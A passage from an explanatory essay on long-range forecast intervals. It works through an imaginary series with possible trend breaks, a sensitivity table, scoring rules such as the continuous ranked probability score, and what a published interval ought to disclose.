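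The upper tail can also depend on how the analyst processes the answers. Among the AI experts in the survey, the 90th percentile of the averaged distribution reached 10% growth a year, the cap Karger and colleagues had placed on the distributions to stop a few extreme answers from dominating. Some experts had forecast growth well above that cap.

### A combined interval for the imaginary series

The imaginary series has a central forecast of 6 orders of magnitude over ten years. If the growth rate is stable, the 90% interval is 3.7 to 8.3. We can now add the chance of a break, which we estimated earlier as 23% given two breaks in 70 years and 64% given two breaks in 15 years.

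Suppose any break comes at year five, the average date if there is exactly one break at a random time in the decade. The series grows by 3 orders of magnitude before the break, then doubles every 6, 10 or 20 months, with equal probability. Those rates add 3.0, 1.8 or 0.9 orders of magnitude in the remaining five years, so the expected totals are 6.0, 4.8 and 3.9.

There is also scatter around each total. The ten yearly shocks still have a combined variance of 0.90. The error in the old growth rate now affects only five years, so its variance falls from 0.75 to 0.19. The two variances add up to 1.09, which gives a standard deviation of 1.04 around each total, compared with 1.28 if there is no break. The final distribution is a weighted average of the four cases, with a weight of 77% or 36% on the stable trend and the rest split equally among the other three.

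With a 23% chance of a break, the 90% interval is 3.3 to 8.1 orders of magnitude and the median is 5.8. With a 64% chance, the interval is 2.8 to 7.8 and the median is 5.3. Allowing for a break moves the interval down but hardly widens it, because none of the three possible new rates is faster than the present one, and one of them, a doubling time of 6 months, is the same as the present rate. The original interval of 3.7 to 8.3 would still contain the outcome 87% of the time with a 23% chance of a break and 83% of the time with a 64% chance.

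The table shows what happens to the 90% interval, in orders of magnitude, if we change one other assumption at a time.

| Assumption | 23% chance of a break | 64% chance of a break |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.3 to 8.1 | 2.8 to 7.8 |
| Break comes immediately | 1.9 to 8.1 | 1.1 to 7.7 |
| New growth rate from Student's t | 3.1 to 8.7 | 2.6 to 11.3 |
| Autocorrelation of 0.5 | 1.8 to 9.7 | 1.5 to 9.2 |

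The third row replaces the three fixed doubling times with the distribution fitted to them earlier, which has a 90% range of 1.4 to 81 months. The fourth row triples all the variances, because a correlation of 0.5 between successive yearly changes triples their long-run variance.

Persistence matters most if a break is unlikely, widening the interval from 4.9 to 7.9 orders of magnitude. If a break is likely, the tails of the distribution for the next growth rate matter most, and they raise the upper limit by 3.5 orders of magnitude, or about 3,000-fold. In the first row, changing the chance of a break from 23% to 64% moves each limit by less than half an order of magnitude. A forecaster could spend a long time estimating the break rate while leaving the more important assumptions at their defaults.

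A limit on growth would help most with the upper tail. Suppose we knew that the quantity could not rise by more than 9 orders of magnitude. In the forecast with an interval from 2.6 to 11.3, about 8% of the probability lies above 9. If growth stops at 9, the interval's upper limit falls to 9 and its lower limit stays at 2.6.

### Are such intervals too wide to guide decisions?

An interval from 3.3 to 8.1 orders of magnitude covers rises from 2,000-fold to 100-million-fold. How useful it is to a planner depends on which outcomes would change the plan.

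Suppose a project is worthwhile if the quantity rises at least 10,000-fold (4 orders of magnitude), and the planner will go ahead if the chance of such a rise is above one half. The stable trend gives a chance of 93%. Across all the versions in the table, the chance is between 62% and 88%, so the planner should go ahead in every case. Now suppose a rise of more than 10 orders of magnitude would be a disaster. The chance of that ranges from 0.2% to 6%, so whether to pay for protection may depend on the assumed tails. Publishing a narrower interval would hide this.

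Width can also change a decision by itself. The Illinois press release reports a more than 35% chance that greenhouse gas concentrations will exceed those in the most severe climate scenario then in use. The wider range of growth rates accounts for this, because fast growth without strong climate policy would raise emissions. A policymaker who saw only the central growth forecast would have missed much of that risk.

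Governments and researchers already use forecasts with very wide ranges. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* estimates the damage from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide using projections of population, income and emissions over about 300 years. Each projection is a range of possible paths. The estimate averages damage over these paths, so it depends on the probabilities of extreme outcomes as well as the central forecast. The US government's earlier estimates used five scenarios up to 2100, which critics said did not cover the true uncertainty.

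A wide interval also tells the planner how much to rely on the forecast compared with other evidence. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* treats a forecast as a noisy signal and combines it with a prior belief. If both are normal, the weight on the forecast is

prior variance / (prior variance + forecast variance)

Suppose similar quantities have usually risen by 4 orders of magnitude over a decade, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The stable-trend forecast of 6, with a standard deviation of 1.28, then gets a weight of 58%, which makes the combined estimate 5.2. If the correlation between consecutive years is 0.5, the forecast's standard deviation rises to 2.2, its weight falls to 31%, and the combined estimate falls to 4.6.

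Rethink Priorities measured how fast forecast noise grew in trials of development programmes and found a gradual, roughly linear increase over 1 to 20 years. If that trend continued, a forecast's weight would take centuries to fall to a tenth. But these results depend heavily on the modelling choices, and they don't account for the possibility that the forecasting model is wrong, which may be the largest source of error.

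### Is a wide interval a way of never being wrong?

A forecaster can avoid being caught out by publishing an enormous interval, but a good score penalises this, as the Winkler score did when Lunsford and West applied the random walk to roughly stationary series. Kaack and colleagues say that a forecast should be as sharp (narrow) as possible as long as its probabilities are right. They use the continuous ranked probability score, which for a single outcome is

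average distance from the forecast's possible values to the outcome − ½ × average distance between two of those values chosen at random

Lower scores are better. For example, two normal forecasts might both be centred on 6 orders of magnitude, with standard deviations of 1.28 and 5. If the outcome is exactly 6, the narrower forecast scores 0.30 and the wider one 1.17. If the outcome is 8, the scores are 1.34 and 1.48, so the wider forecast still scores worse even though the central forecast is wrong by a factor of 100. It scores better only when the miss is larger, so its width is worthwhile only if the forecaster expects such misses to be fairly common.

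The objection still partly applies to long-range forecasts, because there are so few outcomes to score. If a forecaster's 90% intervals are correct, there is a 35% chance that they will contain all of ten independent outcomes. Showing convincingly that the intervals are too wide would take 44 successes in a row, which correct intervals would produce less than 1% of the time. It would take 440 years to get that many independent outcomes from ten-year forecasts of a single series.

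A forecaster can make the claim easier to test by also publishing a 50% interval. If that interval is correct, outcomes should fall outside it half the time, so the chance of seven in a row falling inside would be less than 1%. Forecasts made with the same method for one or two years ahead can be checked sooner, but they mainly test the size of the yearly shocks. They are a weak test of whether the method allows properly for errors in the growth rate or for future breaks.

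### What should a published interval disclose?

Readers can't judge a long-range interval from its limits and stated probability alone. They also need to know which assumptions produced the width:

- **Where the record starts.** The forecaster should explain the choice and show the result for another reasonable starting date.
- **How many eras it contains.** This includes the rule for counting them, since the same data can support more than one answer.
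- **The break rate.** The forecaster should give the chance of a break before the target date, the prior behind it and the assumed timing. If the interval applies only while the present trend lasts, it should come with a clear statement of that condition.
- **Where the tails come from.** They may reflect past errors, a fitted distribution, a physical limit or someone's judgement. Readers should also know about any cap on extreme values and any source of error that the interval leaves out, such as the future shocks missing from Epoch AI's 2022 projection.
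- **Results under alternatives.** Müller and colleagues, for example, publish their growth intervals under three priors for the drift that their data can't measure. For the imaginary series, the most useful alternatives are a higher autocorrelation and a wider distribution for growth after a break, since these change the interval most.
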